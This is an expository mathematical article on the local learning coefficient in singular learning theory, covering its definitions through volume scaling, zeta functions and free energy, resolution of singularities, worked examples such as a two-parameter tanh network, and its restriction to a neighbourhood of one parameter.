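# The local learning coefficient: how it is defined, and what it means at finite scale and away from minima

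## Loss landscapes, singular models and nearly optimal parameters

The local learning coefficient is a number that describes the region around one parameter setting of a statistical model, most often a trained neural network. A good setting usually has others near it that fit almost as well. The coefficient measures how fast the volume of these nearby settings shrinks as the allowed difference in fit gets smaller. When the coefficient is low, many changes to the parameters barely affect the fit, which is why Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proposed it as a measure of a network's complexity in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

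The coefficient belongs to singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry. It is the local form of a quantity that Watanabe calls the learning coefficient and geometers call the real log canonical threshold. According to Kurumadani (2026), *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, researchers estimate the local coefficient to compare training methods, identify stages in the training of language models, and track how individual attention heads (the parts of such a model that move information between positions in a text) specialize.

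### Models, losses and the posterior

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w. The parameter is a list of d real numbers in a bounded region W. For a neural network, it lists all the weights. Adding noise turns a network that computes a function f(x, w) into a parametric model, for instance when the output y is f(x, w) plus a Gaussian error.

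The data come from an unknown distribution q, which statisticians call the truth. The population loss is the expected negative log-likelihood of w under the truth,

L(w) = −E_q[log p(X|w)],

and the training loss is the same average over the n samples actually at hand,

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w).

With Gaussian noise of variance 1, L_n is half the mean squared error plus a constant. For a classifier or a language model, it is the cross-entropy. Training lowers L_n. L is the value L_n approaches at a fixed w as the number of samples grows.

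A third function measures how far the model at w lies from the truth. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K(w) = ∫ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x|w)] dx, which is never negative and equals zero exactly when p(x|w) and q are the same distribution. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two terms gives

L(w) = K(w) + S, where S = −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx

is the entropy of the truth. Since S does not depend on w, the two functions have the same minima and the same differences between any two parameters, and one can speak of a single loss landscape. (Lau and colleagues print the relation with a minus sign in front of the entropy. Their results use only differences, so nothing in them changes.)

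The optimal parameters are those that minimize K over W, and W_0 denotes the set of them. If the minimum is zero, some parameter reproduces the truth exactly, and the truth is called "realizable".

The remaining definitions are Bayesian. A prior density φ(w) says how plausible each parameter is before any data arrive. Multiplying it by the likelihood of the sample, which is exp(−nL_n(w)), and rescaling to total mass 1 gives the posterior. The tempered posterior has one more knob, an inverse temperature β, and is proportional to

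exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w).

At β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, at β = 0 it is the prior, and as β grows the mass gathers on the parameters that fit the sample best. The free energy is

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The integral is the probability the model assigns to the whole sample, averaged over the prior, so a low free energy means that the model and prior together predicted the data well. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, states that going from n samples to n + 1 raises the free energy, on average, by exactly the average loss of the Bayesian prediction for a new observation. A model whose free energy grows slowly therefore generalizes well, at least when it is used for Bayesian prediction. Gradient descent does not sample from a posterior, and whether it favors the same parameters as the posterior is an open question. Most of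 what follows uses the posterior to study the shape of L.

### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if it meets two conditions that classical statistics assumes. It must be identifiable, meaning that different parameters give different distributions, and its Fisher information matrix, whose entries are the expected products of the partial derivatives of log p(x|w), must be positive definite at every w. A model that fails either condition is singular. If the matrix is degenerate at w, then w can move in some direction without changing the distribution to first order. At a parameter that reproduces the true distribution, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of K, its matrix of second derivatives, so the second condition means that K curves upward in every direction there.

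The use of "regular" and "singular" varies a little. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) applies the terms to a single parameter, depending on whether the Fisher matrix is positive definite there, while Watanabe applies them to a true distribution and a model taken together.

A network with two parameters shows what goes wrong. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, take it from a textbook of Watanabe's. The input x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the network computes a·tanh(bx), and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Suppose the truth is zero, so that y is pure noise. Then

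K(a, b) = ½ a² ∫ tanh²(bx) dx,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This vanishes if a = 0, because the network then multiplies its hidden unit by nothing, and it also vanishes if b = 0, because the hidden unit is then constantly zero. Every parameter (a, 0) and every parameter (0, b) is optimal. The optimal set W_0 consists of two lines that cross at the origin.

Neither the plain parameter count nor the rank of the Hessian correctly measures how many parameters this network has for statistical purposes. The plain count is two, but at (1, 0) moving along the first line leaves K unchanged, and only a change in b raises it. The Hessian there has one zero eigenvalue and one equal to 1/3, so its rank is one, as it is at (0, 1). At the origin, however, the whole Hessian is zero, so its rank is zero, even though moving along the diagonal a = b = t raises K by about t⁴/6. The tutorial *DSLT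 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* rejects the rank of the Hessian for the same reason, because an effective dimension of zero should mean that the loss is flat, and it is not.

The effective number of parameters also depends on the true function. If that function is tanh(x), only (1, 1) and its mirror image (−1, −1) are optimal, and K curves upward in both directions at each point, so two is now a sensible count even though the architecture is the same. For a regular model with d parameters, the count is d whatever the data look like.

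Larger networks are singular in the same way, but more extensively. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial weight vector, so no region of parameter space is regular. Mixture models, hidden Markov models, Boltzmann machines and matrix factorizations are also singular.

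### Measuring volume instead of counting parameters

In the regular case the parameter count has a geometric meaning, and it is this meaning that survives in singular models. Let w* be the single optimal parameter of a regular model whose truth is realizable. Close to w*, K is a quadratic bowl. After a rotation of the axes it becomes a sum of squares,

K ≈ c_1u_1² + c_2u_2² + … + c_du_d²,

with every coefficient positive. Now allow a tolerance ε, and collect the parameters with K below ε. They fill an ellipsoid whose half-width along the i-th axis is √(ε/c_i). Its volume is

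V(ε) ≈ ω_d · ε^(d/2) / √(c_1c_2⋯c_d),

where ω_d is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. How steep the bowl is affects only the constant in front. The exponent is d/2 for every bowl. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^(d/2), which in the language of coding means that one needs d/2 more bits to pin a parameter down to the stricter standard.

The free energy depends on this volume by a short, rough argument. The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where K is far below 1/n and negligible where K is far above it. Integrating it against a smooth prior therefore gives about V(1/n), up to a constant, and minus the logarithm of V(1/n) is (d/2) log n plus a constant. A careful version of the calculation, with the random training loss in place of K, yields

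F_n = nL_n(w*) + (d/2) log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, attributes the middle term to not knowing w*, with each parameter contributing ½ log n. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models, is this formula with w* replaced by the best-fitting parameter and the remainder dropped. In a tempered posterior, the relevant tolerance is about 1/(nβ), so nβ acts as the sample size.

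BIC penalizes every weight, so it would almost never select a large network. Murfet and colleagues call this use of BIC a mathematical error, because the derivation of BIC holds only for regular models. The volume formula itself fails for the tanh network with a zero truth. The product of the curvatures is zero at every optimal parameter, so the formula gives an infinite volume for a region that lies inside a bounded square. Measures of a minimum's "flatness" have the same problem when they rely on the determinant of the Hessian.

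The volume itself is still finite, so we can measure how it shrinks as ε falls. Here a and b range from −1 to 1, a square of area 4. Because tanh(bx) is never larger in size than bx, K is at most a²b²/6, and so every parameter with |b| below √(6ε) is within tolerance. At ε = 0.0001, this strip alone has an area of about 0.098. For an ordinary two-parameter bowl, K = ½(a² + b²), the area within the same tolerance is about 0.00063, roughly 150 times smaller. If ε falls by a further factor of 100, the strip's area shrinks by a factor of 10 and the bowl's by a factor of 100. The network therefore has far more nearly optimal parameters than the bowl, although both have two parameters, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. The learning coefficient is the exponent that replaces d/2 in such cases. At a crossing like this one, the volume also has a logarithmic factor, and finding both the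 exponent and the power of the logarithm in general takes algebraic geometry.

### From the whole space to one parameter

Watanabe first developed the theory for the parameter space as a whole. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved that the free energy of a singular model has a log n term. Twice this term's coefficient equals the number of parameters in regular models and is smaller in models such as neural networks. Lau and colleagues credit the definition of the coefficient to Watanabe (2001), *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*. The volume picture dates from the same years, when a Japanese grant summary, KAKEN's *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, recorded Watanabe's finding that one can compute prediction accuracy from the dimension of the volume of parameters whose divergence lies below a fixed value. Watanabe's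 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, gave the general account and defined the threshold at a single optimal point.

Murfet and colleagues applied the pointwise version to deep learning in 2020. They considered an optimal parameter near which K is a sum of d′ squares, with d′ smaller than d, and does not depend on the other d − d′ coordinates. The volume near that point scales as ε^(d′/2), and they called twice the exponent the volume codimension at the point. This codimension is an effective number of parameters. In the tanh network whose true function is zero, it equals one everywhere on the two lines except at the crossing. Where K has no such form, they still defined the codimension by volume, so the effective number of parameters may not be a whole number.

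Lau and colleagues named the local learning coefficient in 2023, extended it to local minima of L that need not be global minima, and introduced a way to estimate it in large networks. They published the work at AISTATS in 2025. The extension to local minima matters in practice because, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes, one rarely has access to a global minimizer.

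A local definition raises difficulties that the global theory does not have, including how large the neighborhood may be. Around the optimal parameter (0.1, 0) of the tanh network, a disk of radius 0.05 contains part of only one line of optimal parameters, while a disk of radius 0.2 also contains the point where the two lines cross. Nothing so far guarantees that the two disks give the same learning coefficient.

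At finite scale, where the tolerance is small but does not go to zero, the posterior can spread as if the truth were singular even when it is not. Suppose the truth is 0.1·tanh(0.1x). There are exactly two optimal parameters, each a separate quadratic minimum of K, but K is only about 0.000017 everywhere on the two lines. Until n approaches 60,000, the truth is hard to distinguish from zero using the data, so the posterior spreads along both lines. Wei and Lau plot posteriors for a network of this kind and find them far from Gaussian at 5,000 samples, even when the true parameter is away from the point where the lines cross.

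The chosen parameter may not be a minimum. When the truth is tanh(x), the gradient vanishes at the origin, but raising a and b together lowers the loss, so the origin is a saddle. The set of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the origin's by less than ε then includes a region where the loss is lower than at the origin, so the set's area does not shrink to zero with ε. Levine lists the right replacement for the coefficient at a saddle as an open problem. This difficulty comes up constantly in work on trained networks, because a network in mid-training has usually not reached a minimum. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) nevertheless treats the neighborhood of each parameter along the training path as its own Bayesian model.

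## The global learning coefficient: volume, zeta function and free energy

Two of these difficulties disappear when the region is the whole parameter space W. There is no neighborhood to choose, and a continuous loss on a closed and bounded W always reaches its minimum, so saddles do not come up. We write K_0 for the minimum of K over W and w_0 for any parameter in the optimal set W_0. The learning coefficient λ of the whole space has three definitions, from geometry, complex analysis and statistics, and most of the theory consists of relating them to one another.

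### Three definitions

The volume definition carries on from the quadratic bowl. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters with K − K_0 < ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant and the multiplicity m is a positive integer, equal to 1 in the simplest cases. Equivalently, λ is the limit of log V(ε)/log ε.

The second definition uses a function of a complex number z, the zeta function of the model:

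ζ(z) = ∫ (K(w) − K_0)^z φ(w) dw.

For positive z the integral is finite. For negative z the integrand tends to infinity near W_0, and the integral diverges once z falls to −λ. If many parameters are nearly optimal, the integral diverges at a z close to zero, so λ is small. The integral does not define ζ beyond −λ, but ζ extends to the whole complex plane apart from isolated poles, all of them negative rational numbers. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m.

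In the statistical definition, λ is the coefficient of log n in the free energy F_n. It is easiest to begin with a version that has no randomness, in which K − K_0 stands in for the training loss:

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−n(K(w) − K_0)) φ(w) dw ≈ C n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

Minus the logarithm of Z(n) then grows like λ log n.

Published values need care because conventions differ. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) and *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) raise K to the power −z, so their λ is the smallest positive pole. Both also define a threshold for the functions whose squares sum to K, which equals 2λ.

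The definitions agree under conditions listed in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012). They require the parameter space to be compact (closed and bounded) and defined by finitely many analytic inequalities. The log density ratio log[p(x|w_0)/p(x|w)] must be analytic in w, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. The prior must be a positive smooth function times a non-negative analytic one. A further condition, on the variance of the log density ratio, matters only for the free energy of real data.

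Analyticity rules out losses that are too flat. The function exp(−1/w²) is smooth and has its minimum at w = 0, but the interval on which it stays below ε has length 2/√(log(1/ε)). This shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so no positive λ exists. ReLU networks are not analytic either, since a ReLU has a kink at zero. Lau and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that many results hold without some of them.

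The prior must also be positive on W_0 for λ to describe the loss alone. For K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, the exponent is 1/2 under a uniform prior. It rises to 1 under a prior proportional to |w|, which vanishes at the optimum and makes the weighted volume proportional to ε. Watanabe gives the practical example of Jeffreys' prior, a standard "uninformative" choice that is zero at a model's singularities and makes λ at least d/2. A prior that lies between two positive constants near W_0 changes only the constant c.

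### Why the definitions agree

Both ζ(z) and Z(n) depend on w only through the excess loss K(w) − K_0. One can therefore sort the parameters by their excess loss t and integrate over t instead. Let v(t) be the derivative of V(t), with volume weighted by the prior. Then v(t) dt is the volume of parameters whose excess loss lies between t and t + dt. Physicists call such a function a density of states. In terms of v,

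ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt and Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nt) v(t) dt.

The zeta function is the Mellin transform of v, and Z(n) is its Laplace transform.

Suppose that the volume follows an exact power law, V(t) = c t^λ, for t up to 1. Then v(t) = cλ t^(λ−1), and the Mellin transform is

ζ(z) = cλ ∫ t^(z+λ−1) dt = cλ/(z + λ),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. It has a single pole, at −λ. For the Laplace transform, substitute s = nt:

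Z(n) = cλ n^(−λ) ∫ s^(λ−1) e^(−s) ds ≈ c Γ(λ+1) n^(−λ).

The remaining integral runs from 0 to n and tends to a constant, which is a value of the gamma function Γ. The dependence on n therefore comes from the substitution, which turns a power of the loss into the same power of 1/n. This makes precise the rough argument that Z(n) is about V(1/n).

V generally has further terms. A term t^α with α larger than λ adds a pole at −α and a contribution of order n^(−α) to Z(n), which is smaller than the leading one. A logarithm in V raises the order of the pole and puts a power of log n in Z(n). Only parameters near W_0 affect the poles and these powers. Parameters whose excess loss is above some fixed δ add at most e^(−nδ) to Z(n), and they add no poles to ζ because K − K_0 stays away from zero there.

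This argument assumes a volume law and derives the pole from it. Conversely, if ζ extends to the whole plane and we know its poles, an inverse Mellin transform recovers v term by term, and integrating v gives V. Lin writes out the coefficients of each expansion in terms of the others. The correspondence is older than singular learning theory, and Grulha (2026), in *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets*, traces it to Atiyah, Varchenko and Igusa. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) derives the growth of the free energy without the Mellin transform, using elementary probability. It is harder to explain why ζ should extend at all, or why V should follow a power law, when K can be any non-negative analytic function.

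### Resolution of singularities

If K − K_0 were a product of powers of the coordinates, the integrals would be easy. By a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, one can always reach this form by changing coordinates. There is a space M of the same dimension d and an analytic map w = g(u) from M to the parameter space, and in suitable coordinates near each point of M

K(g(u)) − K_0 = u_1^(2k_1) u_2^(2k_2) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

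φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u_1^(h_1) u_2^(h_2) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|.

Here |g′(u)| is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which g stretches or shrinks volume, and b is a positive function. The exponents k_j and h_j are non-negative integers. The powers of u_j in the first line are even because K − K_0 is never negative. Away from W_0, g is one-to-one. Over W_0, it may collapse a curve or surface of M onto a single point, which is how it removes crossings and cusps. Since W is compact, finitely many coordinate patches are enough.

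The zeta function is now a finite sum of integrals, one for each patch, and in each patch the integrand is a product of powers. Leaving b aside, the integral splits into factors of the form

∫ u^(2kz+h) du = 1/(2kz + h + 1),

with u running from 0 to 1. The factor has a pole where 2kz + h + 1 = 0, at z = −(h+1)/(2k). The variation of b only adds poles further to the left. The patches cannot cancel one another's leading poles either, because their contributions are all positive. The largest pole is therefore the one whose ratio is smallest:

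λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

where the minimum runs over all coordinates in all patches. A coordinate with k_j = 0 has no pole, and its ratio counts as infinite. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that share the minimum.

A larger k_j makes the loss flatter near u_j = 0, so more parameters are nearly optimal, while a larger h_j means that g maps the region near u_j = 0 to a smaller part of the original space, so fewer are. Each ratio is a fraction of whole numbers, and λ is the smallest of finitely many such ratios, so λ is rational.

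A function has many resolutions, and the theorem does not specify which one to use. Grulha notes that further coordinate changes of this kind can add new, larger ratios but do not change the minimum. This follows from the volume definition, because V(ε) does not depend on how it is computed.

### Worked examples

The loss x²y⁴ on the square from −1 to 1 needs no resolution. It is already a product of powers, the Jacobian exponents are zero, and the ratios are 1/2 for x and 1/4 for y. So λ = 1/4. In this case all the functions have simple exact forms. Integrating over y the width of the region where |x|y² < √ε gives

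V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2),

and the zeta function, with respect to plain area, is 4/((2z+1)(4z+1)). Its poles at −1/4 and −1/2 are the two exponents in V with their signs reversed. The Laplace integral is approximately 7.25 n^(−1/4) − 3.54 n^(−1/2), with the same exponents again.

The loss x⁴ + y⁴ is a sum, so it does need a change of coordinates. The standard one is a blow-up at the origin, which replaces the origin by the set of all directions through it. In the part of the plane where |y| ≤ |x|, set

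x = u, y = uv,

so that v is the slope y/x and lies between −1 and 1. Then

x⁴ + y⁴ = u⁴(1 + v⁴),

and the Jacobian determinant is u. The factor 1 + v⁴ is never zero, so a slight rescaling of u absorbs it. What remains is u⁴ with Jacobian exponent 1, and the ratio is (1+1)/4 = 1/2. The part where |x| ≤ |y| gives the same ratio by symmetry, and λ = 1/2.

The same substitution turns x² + y² into u²(1 + v²), again with Jacobian u, so the ratio is (1+1)/2 = 1, the regular value d/2. Watanabe uses the d-dimensional version of this blow-up to prove that every regular model has λ = d/2. The same blow-up also explains a general rule in *Singular learning theory* (Pepin Lehalleur, 2024) that λ = d/N for a non-negative polynomial whose terms all have degree N and which vanishes only at the origin.

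| Loss | Region | V(ε) | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Largest pole | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | unit disk | πε | 0.00031 | −1 | 1 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | x⁴ + y⁴ < 1 | 3.71 ε^(1/2) | 0.037 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| x²y⁴ | square, side 2 | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 0.76 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

At the origin, the learning coefficients of the losses x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y⁴ differ by a factor of two. Both Hessians are zero there, so any measure based on second derivatives has the same value for both losses.

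Two rules in Watanabe's 2022 review shorten these calculations. If K is a sum of two losses in separate variables, each with minimum zero, their coefficients add. For example, x⁴ and y⁴ each have coefficient 1/4, so x⁴ + y⁴ has 1/2. If K is a product of such losses, its coefficient is the smaller of the two. Since x² has 1/2 and y⁴ has 1/4, x²y⁴ has 1/4. Lin proves each rule using the definition that makes the proof easy. For a sum, the exponential in Z(n) factors, so Z(n) is a product of two integrals and their powers of n multiply. For a product, the zeta function factors, and its largest pole is the larger of the two factors' largest poles.

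The tanh network with a zero truth has λ = 1/2, half of the regular value 1. On the square from −1 to 1, its divergence K lies between 0.09a²b² and a²b²/6. A loss that stays between two positive multiples of another has the same λ, so K has the same λ as a²b². Since a²b² is a product of powers with both ratios equal to 1/2, λ is 1/2, and the logarithm arises because the two ratios are equal.

Sometimes different patches give different ratios. Watanabe resolves the divergence of a small network with three parameters,

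K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴,

using four patches. In one of them a and b stay as they are and c = ab(bs − 1), where s is the new third coordinate. Substituting gives K = a²b⁴(s² + 1), and the Jacobian is |ab²|. The ratio for a is (1+1)/2 = 1 and the ratio for b is (2+1)/4 = 3/4. Two of the patches have a smallest ratio of 1 and the other two have 3/4, so λ = 3/4. A regular model with three parameters would have 3/2.

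### Why λ is at most d/2

An upper bound on λ can be proved without resolution of singularities. Suppose that some optimal parameter w_0 lies in the interior of W and the prior is positive there. The gradient of K is zero at w_0, so close to w_0, K − K_0 is at most C|w − w_0|² for some constant C. For small ε, every parameter within a distance √(ε/C) of w_0 is therefore within tolerance. These parameters fill a ball whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so V(ε) cannot shrink faster than ε^(d/2), and λ ≤ d/2.

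When the Hessian at w_0 has rank r smaller than d, a box does better than a ball. Give the box sides of order ε^(1/2) in the r directions in which K curves upward and sides of order ε^(1/4) in the other d − r directions. Along those other directions K has no quadratic term, and it has no cubic term either, because a cubic would take K below its minimum on one side. The leading terms that remain, the fourth-order ones and the mixed ones, are all of order ε inside the box. Its volume is of order ε^(r/2 + (d−r)/4), which gives

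λ ≤ (d + r)/4 < d/2.

The bound is exact for x⁴ + y⁴, but for x²y⁴ it gives 1/2, twice the true value. Graziani proves a bound of the same form for networks with polynomial activations. In that bound, d is the number of parameters left after removing the network's symmetries, and r is the rank of the derivative of the map from weights to functions. Graziani also finds that the set of functions a network can represent may cross itself without lowering λ, as long as this rank does not drop at any of the parameters involved.

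The interior assumption is necessary. If K − K_0 = w on [0, 1], the minimum is at an endpoint where the slope is not zero. Then V(ε) = ε, and λ = 1 with only one parameter. At a boundary, the shape of the region also matters. Lin integrates xy² over a small triangle at the corner of the positive quadrant. The exponent is 2/3 for the triangle with x ≤ y and 1/2 for the one with y ≤ x.

### Changing coordinates

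The same model can have many parameterizations, and a measure of complexity should not depend on which one a programmer happened to choose. Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not, as long as the change of coordinates is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Such a change multiplies small volumes by its Jacobian determinant, which on a compact region lies between two positive constants c_1 and c_2. If Ṽ(ε) is the volume in the new coordinates, then

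c_1 V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c_2 V(ε).

Taking logarithms and dividing by log ε removes the constants in the limit, so both volumes have the same exponent.

At any fixed ε, however, the volumes differ. Stretching the first coordinate of x² + y² by a factor of 10 increases the area of the nearly optimal region from πε to 10πε and reduces the determinant of the Hessian from 4 to 0.04. By either measure the minimum has become much flatter, though the model is the same and the coefficient is still 1. Lau and colleagues point out that rescaling the weights of a feedforward network has the same effect, and that this has discredited complexity measures based on the Hessian.

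The inverse has to be smooth as well. Let w = s³ in the loss w². The map is smooth and one-to-one, but the loss becomes s⁶, and if s has a uniform prior, the coefficient drops from 1/2 to 1/6. The Jacobian 3s² vanishes at the optimum, so the inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope there. If the prior on s includes the Jacobian, then h = 2 and 2k = 6, and the coefficient is (2+1)/6 = 1/2 again. The blow-ups in a resolution are not invertible on W_0, so the formula for λ has to include the exponents h_j.

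### From the divergence to the training loss

The free energy of real data contains L_n, which is random, where Z(n) contains K. Assume for simplicity that K_0 = 0. The excess training loss L_n(w) − L_n(w_0) is an average over n samples, and its mean is K(w). Close to W_0 the variance of a single term is at most proportional to K (this is the extra condition on the log density ratio), so the average fluctuates by about √(K/n). Watanabe accordingly writes

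n(L_n(w) − L_n(w_0)) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) ξ_n(w),

where ξ_n(w) is random with mean zero and a size that does not grow with n. The integral gets most of its mass from parameters with nK(w) of order 1. There the noise is as large as the signal, however big the sample, but it is no larger.

On W_0 itself, the definition of ξ_n reduces to 0/0. The simplest example is a Gaussian with unknown mean w and variance 1, when the true mean is 0. Then K = w²/2, and ξ_n(w) equals √(2n)·X̄ for positive w and −√(2n)·X̄ for negative w, where X̄ is the sample mean, so it jumps at the optimum. Dividing by w/√2 instead of its absolute value removes the jump. A singular model may not allow such a division in the original coordinates, but it always does after a resolution, because the product u_1^(k_1)⋯u_d^(k_d) divides the log density ratio exactly. The quotient gives a well-defined ξ_n(u), so resolution handles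 the noise as well as the volume. As n grows, ξ_n(u) converges to a Gaussian process (a random function whose values are jointly Gaussian).

In the Gaussian example one can carry out the integral over w, and the result is

F_n ≈ nL_n(0) + ½ log n − ½ nX̄² − log(√(2π) φ(0)).

The coefficient of log n is λ = 1/2, as expected. The last term is a constant that depends on the prior. The term ½ nX̄² is half the square of a standard normal variable for every n, so it neither grows nor converges as n increases. With a million samples, ½ log n is about 6.9, while ½ nX̄² has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

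Watanabe's theorem has the same structure for singular models:

F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + R_n.

The remainder R_n stays bounded in probability and converges in distribution as n grows. It includes the constant in the volume law and the effects of the prior and ξ_n. According to Levine, in a regular model the limit is a constant minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. In a singular model the limit is usually not Gaussian or chi-squared and depends on the whole random function ξ on the resolved space.

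The theorem also connects λ to prediction. When the sample grows from n to n + 1, the λ log n term in the free energy grows by λ log(n+1) − λ log n, which is about λ/n. Watanabe proves that the average loss of the Bayesian prediction exceeds the minimum L(w_0) by this same amount, λ/n, to leading order. Halving λ therefore reduces the excess loss as much as doubling the sample does. Both results hold in the limit of large n, and neither gives a sample size at which it becomes accurate. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a version for finite samples.

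BIC replaces the unknown w_0 with the best-fitting parameter. In a regular, realizable model, this lowers the leading term of the free energy by d/2 on average. Watanabe warns against the same substitution in singular models, where the difference is still bounded but much larger, because the improvement in fit depends on the maximum of the random function ξ over the whole optimal set.

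## Restricting the definition to a neighborhood of one parameter

The local learning coefficient is the global coefficient of a smaller problem. Take a local minimum w* of the population loss L, and a closed ball B around it in which no parameter has a lower loss than w*. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, an early version of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, treat this ball as a parameter space of its own. The model and the truth stay the same, and the prior becomes

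φ̄(w) = φ(w)/Vol(B), where Vol(B) = ∫_B φ(w) dw,

so that its total mass on the ball is 1. A closed ball is compact, and a single analytic inequality, |w − w*|² ≤ ρ², defines it. The theorems about the whole space W therefore carry over to the ball.

### The definition on a ball

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in B with L(w) − L(w*) < ε. The local learning coefficient λ(w*) and the local multiplicity m(w*) are the numbers for which

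V(ε) ≈ c ε^(λ(w*)) (−log ε)^(m(w*)−1)

as ε goes to zero. In the second form, −λ(w*) is the largest pole of

ζ(z, w*) = ∫_B (K(w) − K(w*))^z φ̄(w) dw.

The third form uses the local free energy, which is the usual integral taken over the ball alone:

F_n(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*)−1) log log n + R_n,

where R_n again stays bounded in probability. This integral contains φ and not φ̄, which adds −log Vol(B) to the free energy. For a ball with a thousandth of the prior's mass, that is about 6.9, whatever the sample size.

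The free energy form needs two conditions that the volume form does not. The first is relatively finite variance, a condition on the log density ratio that the global theorem also needs. Within the ball, it requires, among other things, that all parameters with the same loss as w* give the same distribution. Relatively finite variance holds automatically when w* reproduces the true distribution, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. The second condition, which they also assume, is that no parameter in the ball with the same loss as w* has a lower local coefficient. Whether this holds depends on the size of the ball.

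The tutorial *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* points out that one can define a local free energy for any compact region and use it to compare regions. The posterior probability of a region is exp(F_n − F_n(region)). If two regions have the same minimum loss, the posterior probability of the one with the lower coefficient grows relative to the other's as a power of n. When the losses differ, the term nL_n(w*) also matters, so a lower coefficient alone does not show that a region has higher posterior probability.

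### Definitions that do not mention a ball

Watanabe defines the threshold at a point w* directly from a resolution of singularities. The threshold λ(w*) is the smallest ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over the coordinate patches that contain a point lying over w*, with the coordinates centered at that point. This definition does not use a ball around w*.

Murfet and colleagues did use a small closed ball for their volume codimension, but they extracted the exponent by comparing two tolerances. For a fixed factor s other than 1, the codimension is

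2 · lim log[V(sε)/V(ε)]/log s,

with the limit taken as ε goes to zero. If V follows the volume law, V(sε)/V(ε) tends to s^λ, and the expression equals 2λ. The constant c cancels. The logarithmic factor drops out as well, because the ratio of log(sε) to log ε tends to 1.

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) defines the local coefficient at an optimal parameter w*, where the loss K(w*) = 0, as the supremum of the values of c for which K(w)^(−c) φ(w) has a finite integral over some neighborhood of w*. This agrees with Watanabe's definition because, in resolution coordinates, the integral is finite exactly when c is below every ratio (h+1)/(2k), just as for the zeta function.

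Checking integrability is often the quickest way to find a local learning coefficient. Graziani considers a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, whose activation function is a power. If the activation is the square, the network computes b(ax)² = a²b x². When the truth is zero, K is proportional to a⁴b², which is the loss x²y⁴ from the earlier example with b in place of x and a in place of y. Near a point (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, the factor a⁴ is nearly constant and b^(−2c) is integrable for c below 1/2, so the coefficient is 1/2. Near a point (0, b) with b ≠ 0, a^(−4c) is integrable for c below 1/4, so the coefficient is 1/4. At the origin both conditions apply, and the coefficient is also 1/4. All these parameters compute the zero function, but the log n term in the free energy is twice as large where only the output weight is zero as where the input weight is zero.

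Tables of thresholds from algebraic geometry do not usually help, because most of them concern complex numbers. Aoyagi notes that complex thresholds are at most 1, while real ones can be larger. For example, x² + y² + z² has a real threshold of 3/2, the regular value for three parameters. Over the complex numbers it vanishes on a cone instead of at a single point, and its threshold is 1.

### Why all small enough balls agree

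A smaller ball contains fewer nearly optimal parameters, so shrinking the ball can raise the exponent but cannot lower it. We still have to show that the exponent eventually stops changing.

In each patch of a resolution over a compact ball around w*, the equation u_j = 0 describes a surface on which the loss is minimal, provided k_j is positive. Each of these surfaces has its own ratio, and finitely many surfaces suffice because the ball is compact. The resolution map sends each surface onto a closed set in parameter space, its image. If an image does not contain w*, a small enough ball around w* misses it. Since there are finitely many images, one ball misses all those that do not contain w*. In this ball and every smaller one around w*, only the ratios in Watanabe's definition remain, and the exponent is the smallest of them. *Divisorial persistent homology and volume asymptotics of complex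 pairs* (2026) uses this argument for complex functions. The argument also works for real functions, because it requires only finitely many surfaces with closed images.

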